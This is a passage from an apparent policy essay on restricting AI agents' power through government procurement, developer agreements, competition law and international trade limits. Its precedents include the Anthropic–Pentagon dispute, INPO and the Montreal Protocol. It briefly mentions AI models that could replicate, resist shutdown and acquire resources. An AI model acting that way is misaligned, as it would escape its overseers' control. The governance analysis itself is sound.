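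The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which remains in place, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Courts may presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used solely for work, or the loss of personal data files. A shop that went out of business because of a rival's unrestricted AI agent could not claim under the directive.

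## Imposing it through government purchasing

A government can also impose a restriction on the power of AI systems by buying only systems that comply with it. It can often do this without a new law, because any customer may decide what to buy. Developers that want government contracts then have a financial reason to comply, and some may apply the same restriction to the products they sell to everyone else.

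### When a contract condition spreads to other customers

Suppose a government department wants AI agents to order its supplies and will buy only agents with the shop agent's spending cap and approval rules. A developer can give up the department's business, make a separate restricted version for it, or restrict the version that all its customers use. The best choice depends on three annual amounts.

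- G is the profit from the government contract, before the cost of any second version.
- K is the cost of building and maintaining a second version.
- L is the profit the developer would lose from its other customers by restricting their version too.

A separate version adds G − K to the developer's profit, and a single restricted version adds G − L. The developer therefore sells everyone the restricted version if L is smaller than both K and G. In these invented cases, G is $100 million.

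| Cost of a second version (K) | Loss from restricting everyone (L) | Most profitable choice | Added profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | Restrict everyone's version | $80 million |
| $80 million | $90 million | Make a separate version | $20 million |
| $120 million | $150 million | Give up the contract | None |

L also depends on what rivals do. In the earlier market-share example with three equal developers, a developer that restricts its other customers' version loses 17.8 percentage points of the market if neither rival does the same, 21 points if one does, and 24.3 if both do. If each point is worth $4 million, L is about $71 million, $84 million or $97 million. If K is $80 million, one developer would restrict every customer's version, but the other two would then do better to make separate versions. A contract condition may therefore lead only some developers to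 restrict the version they sell to everyone.

K is probably low for many power restrictions. A spending cap, for example, is a setting that a developer can switch on for the government and leave off for shops. Developers already make separate government versions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov is a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, who face fewer limits on use than commercial customers. The ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

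A government can rule out separate versions by buying only from developers that restrict everything they sell. K then no longer matters, and a developer complies if G is greater than L. This works only if the government is a large enough customer.

### The airbag cars

In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a rule requiring new cars to have automatic crash protection, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The Supreme Court held the revocation unlawful in 1983. In the meantime the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars and other supplies for federal agencies, had become interested in buying cars with airbags.

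Ford was the only company to bid. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, GSA bought 5,000 of Ford's 1985 Tempos with driver's airbags and later 1,500 of the 1987 model. NHTSA joined in the first purchase. The Defense Department bought another 300. UPI's *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* put the price of the 1,500 cars at $12 million, or $8,000 each.

The purchase was partly an experiment. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) concluded that NHTSA could lawfully run it as research and could encourage other fleet owners to order similar cars. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* (1987) covers these cars and a group of police cars retrofitted with airbags. By July 1987 they had driven over 200 million miles, and airbags had inflated in 112 crashes, leaving 103 of the drivers with minor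 injuries or none. Without a comparison group, these figures do not show how many injuries the airbags prevented. The cars provided better evidence on reliability. NHTSA later counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated and knew of none in which they had failed to inflate. Two airbags had inflated without a crash, but neither hurt anyone.

Ford later offered airbags to other customers, and several insurers bought the cars for their own fleets. In 1988 Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in six of its car lines (Automotive Fleet, 1988).

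By then, however, the law had changed. In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed an order requiring airbags or automatic belts in all new cars by 1989, starting with 10% of each manufacturer's 1987 models, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). That order, not GSA's purchase, is why every manufacturer had to install some kind of automatic protection.

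But the order doesn't explain why Chrysler chose airbags, since automatic belts would also have satisfied it. The government cars' good record, pressure from insurers and drivers' dislike of automatic belts may all have contributed. The government's purchase was too small to have made airbags much cheaper, because Americans bought more than ten million new cars a year. Airbags became universal only after Congress specifically required them in a 1991 law, starting with the 1998 models.

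Governments can also ask for more than sellers will provide at the price. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) reports that only one manufacturer bid on an order for 3,177 sedans, worth about $4.5 million.

A similar purchase of AI agents might be most valuable as an experiment. If a government bought 5,000 restricted agents and ran some of the same tasks with unrestricted ones, it could measure how much less useful the restriction makes them, which nobody has yet done properly. The result might be less encouraging than it was for airbags, which raised the price of cars without making them slower.

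### Catalytic regulation

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes that governments reward AI safety instead of requiring it. He argues that American politicians are unlikely to pass strict rules while they see AI as a race with China, but might support incentives. He also thinks researchers don't yet know enough about AI safety to write good mandates. Incentives could produce that knowledge and establish practices that courts later treat as reasonable care.

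Arbel proposes several incentives.

- Developers would get tax credits for safety research, modelled on the American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases.
- Customers would get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI services with a safety certificate.
- Developers that lead on safety would get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data.
- The president would award a medal for safety research, and a public leaderboard would rank developers by the safety problems they had solved.

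The customer credit would do most to offset the competitive penalty. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how customers respond to prices implies that a 10% discount raises use by slightly more than 10%. Since taxpayers would fund the discount, the developer's revenue would rise by about the same amount. The credit could therefore offset a restriction that reduced a developer's sales by about a tenth. In the market-share example, a developer that complies alone loses more than half its customers, so the credit would have to be far larger. Foreign developers could also qualify, which would give them a reason to comply without a treaty. Arbel notes that foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

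Developers could claim the research credit for work that mainly makes their models more capable. Arbel accepts that safety and capability research are hard to separate. He proposes audits, and expects modest credits to give companies little reason to cheat. But even genuine safety research would not make a developer restrict its products. The certificate might do so if it required limits such as a spending cap. Arbel's suggested criteria include safeguards against autonomous misuse, which are fairly similar to such limits.

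He is more optimistic about prestige than his evidence justifies. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but careful employers are probably more likely to join.

### What federal buyers ask for now

No current federal purchasing rule seems to require a power restriction, and some recent rules and drafts were meant to remove the limits developers set. In March 2026 GSA published a draft clause for federal AI contracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding the vendor's safety policies.

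The draft would have made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that the developer of the underlying AI complied with the clause, even though it had bought access on standard terms it could not negotiate. A government could use the same method to impose a power restriction on developers that never sell to it directly, but small contractors would have little leverage over those developers.

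After contractors objected, GSA issued a revised clause in June. The revision mainly concerns the protection of government data and drops the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It was still a proposal as of July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

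The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has gone further. In a January 2026 memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. He also wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. A developer that spent two months testing a military version after public release would miss that target. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

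### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defends them on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

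On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

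Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to the use of Claude in work on the department's contracts.

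OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause allowing use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the agreement has the same two limits Anthropic wanted and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. An amendment on March 2 also ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, so it can check for violations, whereas Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude.

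The rivals' terms therefore also included some limits. But OpenAI's weapons clause prohibits only what law or policy already prohibited, while Anthropic wanted a limit that went beyond the law. OpenAI says it asked the Department of War to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would have made them a kind of common rule. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that have agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

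In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the department was free to choose another vendor, but that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

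Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department by arguing that it cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to restrict what other companies buy.

A seller that refuses terms its rivals accept can therefore expect to lose the contract, and may lose much more. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A large estimate helped its case, and a court order had blocked some of the measures since March. The refusal may also have won Anthropic customers. The appeals court's April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cited a message in which Amodei told employees that the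 public saw them as heroes and that their app had reached second place in the App Store.

### Limits on use and limits on power

Anthropic's two limits restricted what the military could use Claude for, not how much power Claude could have. An agent that analyses surveillance footage might have no money, accounts or ability to copy itself, while one that orders spare parts might have all three but no role in operating weapons. The military might accept a spending cap on the parts-ordering agent more readily than it accepted Anthropic's limits, because the cap would also protect the military's budget.

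"Any lawful use" clauses could still undermine power restrictions. Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers from letting an AI agent rent servers unsupervised. Unsupervised renting is lawful, so the clause would override that term. But if a statute imposed the same restriction on everyone, unsupervised renting would no longer be lawful, and the developer could keep its term without violating the clause. This would not work if the statute exempted the military.

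### Barring Chinese models from federal work

Governments can also use purchasing to exclude a group of rivals. In July 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees were investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the chairmen acknowledging that these models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) raises the concern that companies may have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. American developers that restrict their models compete with these Chinese models.

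In a report dated November 20, the House chairmen recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). An earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would generally stop federal agencies themselves from buying or using Chinese AI, according to MeriTalk. These restrictions would limit where customers can use Chinese models, whereas export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy.

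A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would protect American developers from Chinese competition for that work, but contractors could still use Chinese models for other customers. They probably would wherever running two models cost less than giving up the cheaper one. The ban would also judge models by where they come from rather than what they may do, so it would allow an American agent that could copy itself and spend without limit but exclude a Chinese model with a strict spending cap. To support a power restriction, contracts would have to require that restriction of every model, whatever its country of origin.

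## Imposing it by agreement among developers

Developers could also agree among themselves to apply a power restriction. They would not have to wait for a legislature or a large customer, and companies in several countries could join. But such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it. Those companies may have little reason to keep it, and competition law may forbid it.

### What developers have promised

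In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, to publish a plan for staying below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below it. Each company sets its own level, so two of them can keep the same promise while taking very different precautions.

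Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the two texts share many promises, such as checking models for severe threats and disclosing the models' capabilities and limits. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, but lacks the red lines central to the Seoul text. It may have more influence in China, because the alliance that organised it takes guidance from the industry ministry. An earlier pledge from the same alliance helped form the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

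The Frontier Model Forum, which American developers set up in 2023, pays for outside safety research, and its members share information about risks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how this sharing works are public.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is not legally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

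None of these agreements seems to limit the money, accounts or copies that an AI system may have. Individual companies' policies come closer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a model that could survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources for its own operations, which is almost exactly what a power restriction is meant to prevent. But the framework lists this ability only as a subject for research, so finding it in a model does not automatically trigger safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described were dangerous enough to require those safeguards.

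Developers have kept even these modest promises unevenly. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their plans by February 2025. By March, there were twenty signatories, and about twelve had published plans. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

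A company can also keep the promise to publish a plan while committing to little in it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows.

### Two escape clauses

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then lower its safeguards only for the type of risk concerned. It must announce the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its remaining safeguards must be "more protective than the other AI developer".

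When OpenAI announced the framework, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying the company "may adjust our requirements". The conditions limit this freedom less than they seem to. Once one dangerous model is on sale, any other developer can argue that a second adds little risk. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 4. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, so the most careless company would in effect set the standard for all of them.

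OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause or having to announce an adjustment. Its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models already in use when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version of July 8, 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old policy. Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would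 set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
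- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

Anthropic's third commitment applies whether or not it has such a model. If a competitor takes a clearly better precaution, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, provided that doing so would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than it was for the competitor. This commitment does not include a promise to delay.

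| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full safeguards | The company's own plan, which may fall short of what it recommends for the industry |
| What changes it | One rival is careless | All relevant rivals are careful, or none is close |
| Direction of change | Looser | Stricter |
| If evidence about rivals is unclear | Full safeguards stay | The company's own plan stays |

The last row probably matters most, because developers rarely know much about each other's precautions. When OpenAI is unsure, its clause favours keeping the safeguards, whereas Anthropic's stricter commitments don't take effect when Anthropic is unsure. Neither of Anthropic's two commitments to delay applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but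 that is left to its judgement.

These commitments may already matter. In an amended share filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

### When matching works and when it unravels

An escape clause can make a promise more credible, because it lets a developer punish a rival for breaking its own. Suppose the two developers in the earlier example earn these amounts each year: 10 each if both restrict their agents, 6 each if neither does, and 11 for one that drops the restriction alone. If its rival has promised to keep the restriction whatever happens, a developer that cheats earns 11 every year. If the rival will drop its own restriction in response, the cheat earns 11 for one year and 6 a year after that.

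A developer that cheats then gains 1 once and loses 4 in every later year. If it values each year's earnings at 90% of the previous year's, the later losses add up to 36, so it will keep the promise unless it could gain more than 36 by breaking it. The clause has turned a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance problem. It would fail in a race for a single winner, because a developer that expected to win everything would not fear what its rivals did the next year. It would also fail if rivals could not see the breach, and a developer can easily change an agent's permissions secretly.

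The same threat can bring in a company that has not signed. In the earlier market-share example, a developer that does not restrict its agents has 57.6% of the market if its two rivals restrict theirs. Each has 33.3% if all three restrict their agents or if none does. If two developers say they will restrict their agents only if the third does too, the third can no longer expect to get 57.6% by staying out. Its share would be 33.3% whether or not it joined, so even a small benefit from fewer accidents would be a reason to join.

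A single breach or false alarm could end the whole agreement. Suppose each of five developers has a 95% chance of getting through a year without either. If one of these events releases every developer from the agreement, it has a 46% chance of lasting three years. With ten developers, the chance is 21%.

A better clause would require an independent evaluator to confirm the breach. It would let the other developers relax only the restriction the rival had dropped, and only until the rival restored it. OpenAI's clause partly does this, because it applies to one type of risk at a time, but OpenAI confirms the breach itself and the clause has no provision for restoring safeguards.

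### A joint limit under American competition law

If three developers sign a contract not to sell a shop agent that can copy itself, a shop owner who wants one can no longer buy it from any of them. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from limiting customers' choices in this way.

American courts condemn some kinds of agreements among competitors, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without asking whether a particular one did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow joint testing and sharing reports of incidents. An agreement to pause development, delay releases or limit what models can do is much riskier, because a court might see it as a restriction on output.

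Felstead tests this on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause similar work until they have adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pauses.

- If each developer decides alone to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
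- If they sign a contract to pause, a court might well condemn it outright.
- They might instead each hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever it reports that anyone's model has failed. This has much the same effect as a contract between them, but an independent auditor with objective tests gives them a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate competition law.

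A published policy like Anthropic's appendix probably falls under the first arrangement, since each company can write its own and courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. It still carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted.

The rule of reason may not help much either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that engineers must not compete on price for a project. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider this defence because the defence assumed that competition itself was harmful. The argument for a joint power restriction is similar. Developers could argue instead that the restriction makes their products more attractive. This is plausible for a spending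 cap that protects shop owners, but much less so for a ban on self-copying, which mainly protects strangers. The limits that customers would not demand on their own are therefore also the hardest to defend in court.

In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The accusation does not prove that any such agreement exists. But private plaintiffs can normally claim three times their losses, so a developer's lawyers might advise against joining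 even an agreement that would probably be lawful.

### How European law differs

European law is somewhat more open to such agreements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. But it exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

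In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among the manufacturers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe. They had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. Customers lost some cheap machines but saved on electricity, and the Commission also counted the reduction in pollution as a benefit. The case is a good precedent for a joint promise not to sell agents that can copy themselves. However, buyers of restricted agents might not get much of the benefit themselves, as buyers of washing machines did.

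In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An agreement to slow AI research would look more like this case, since it would limit technical development. A limit on the power of AI systems is therefore easier to defend in Europe if it removes a dangerous product and leaves developers free to compete in making safe ones.

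### What an exemption or guidance could do

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government can limit the damages they owe to actual losses. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and are open to review. A permanent cap on what agents may spend would not qualify even for that exception.

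Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance about the risks of frontier AI models. Felstead favours this exemption. It would protect developers that warned one another about self-copying agents, but probably not developers that agreed to stop selling them.

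Official guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones that cover AI safety. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say whether it intends to sue. Neither new guidelines nor a review would stop the department from changing its mind or a customer from suing.

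The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected short opinions from competition experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. For example, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical cables, once packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the company responsible could be liable.

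Felstead also mentions that the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help national defence. Approval gives the participants a defence against competition claims. Developers could instead ask for a law, as the Staffordshire potters did. American courts generally let competitors lobby together, even for a rule that would restrict competition.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

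Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent for self-policing. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Operators at an Ohio plant had made a similar mistake in 1977, but no warning had reached Three Mile Island. In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

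About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who compare the work they observe with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade also costs the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO, so a company cannot easily leave.

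Embarrassment and higher premiums were not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism had far more effect after the shutdown. INPO wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

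Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for the decline, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident.

### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. Nuclear companies believed that one more serious accident, at anyone's plant, could turn the public against all of them. They would also share the cost of the damage under the Price-Anderson Act. Careful companies therefore had good reason to worry about careless ones elsewhere in the country.

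AI developers share this fate only partly. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could lead to strict rules for all, and a large enough one would harm every developer directly. But when the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026, most other developers kept selling theirs. A smaller accident could even help rivals, because customers can switch to them. Even a fully shared fate might not prevent a race, since the labs in Gan's model race despite it.

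The nuclear companies also had much less to lose by cooperating. In 1979 most were local monopolies with prices set by state regulators, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. INPO survived after some states introduced competition in the 1990s, but by then the companies had learned that well-run plants also produced more electricity, whereas a spending cap does not make a shop agent more productive.

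Peer inspection would be harder too. An engineer from a rival developer would see unreleased models and future plans, the kind of information competition authorities least want rivals to share. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already public. Permanent inspectors with no ties to any developer could examine unreleased models and check agents' permission settings more safely. A mutual insurer of the kind Trout proposes could make these inspections a condition of cover.

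The regulator is the hardest part of the nuclear system to copy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a badly run plant before anyone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would allow a suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and quietly removing the spending caps on AI agents would rarely qualify.

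## Dealing with rivals in other countries

No American regulator can close an AI developer in another country the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close an American reactor. A government that wants to restrict the power of AI systems can let foreign developers sell in its market only if they comply with its rule, limit their supply of chips, agree on a treaty with their governments, or accept that the rule won't cover them.

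### Making market access depend on compliance

A national law can bind foreign developers that want to sell in its market, even without help from their governments. If an American statute contained the clause for the shop agent, a Chinese or French developer would have to build in the spending cap before selling to an American shop. Every agent on the American market would then have the same limits.

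Competition for sales in other countries is harder to equalise. If the statute restricted American developers' sales worldwide, a shop in Brazil could buy an unrestricted agent from a foreign rival. If it restricted only their sales in the United States, they would not lose that sale, but their own unrestricted agent would be running in Brazil, with the same internet access as the rival's.

A government can go further and admit foreign developers only if they restrict everything they sell worldwide. This works only if the market is large. Suppose a developer would lose 15% of its revenue by restricting all its products. It will comply if the countries that demand this provide 22% of its revenue, but will give up their customers if they provide only 10%.

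This threat is weaker against a developer that gives away its model as downloadable weights, because that developer has little revenue to lose. The government can still reach the model's users through the shop agent's clause and checks by banks, but only in countries that adopt these measures.

### How the Montreal Protocol shut out non-members

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, while many other countries kept using them. American producers resisted further national limits, but in 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits.

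The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. The Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no party had to start cutting before most of the market was committed.

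Its limits on trade with non-members had three levels, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's copy of the original text.

- Members had to ban imports of the chemicals themselves from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect.
- They also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then to ban imports of those.
- For products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC, they promised only to consider a ban. UNEP lists the decision that followed, in which the members concluded that a ban was not feasible.

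Amendments to the Montreal Protocol extended its ban on imports from non-members to more chemicals and also banned exports to non-members, as the later version from UNEP shows. A company therefore gained little by moving a CFC factory to a non-member country, and a country that stayed outside lost much of its supply. Non-members could keep trading if they showed that they were complying anyway. Members also had to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

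Threats alone might not have brought in poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigerators. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for this help. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

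All this was affordable because chemical companies developed substitute gases that did nearly the same job. Companies such as DuPont could expect to sell them at higher prices. Some of the first substitutes still damaged the ozone layer slightly, and others are powerful greenhouse gases, which the members agreed in 2016 to cut.

UNEP (2022) confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, found in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) that chlorine and bromine from these substances were still declining. The gases last for decades, so the air recovers much more slowly than production falls. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to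 pre-ozone-hole levels since peaking around 2000. It expects the ozone layer there to recover by about 2066 if current policies continue.

Every country has ratified the Protocol, so members rarely had to use the trade bans, and it is hard to say how much the threat of them contributed compared with the money and the substitutes. Members could also detect cheating without relying on governments to be honest. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. AI rules would need a different method of detection, because air samples cannot show whether a developer has removed its agents' spending caps.

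### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system of trade limits for AI. An International AI Organization would check whether each country regulates its developers properly, but would not normally inspect the developers itself.

1. The member countries agree a minimum standard, such as the clause for the shop agent.
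2. Each country writes the standard into its own law and inspects its own developers.
3. The organisation reviews the country's law and how well the country enforces it, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.
5. A country that does not apply these trade limits loses its own certificate.

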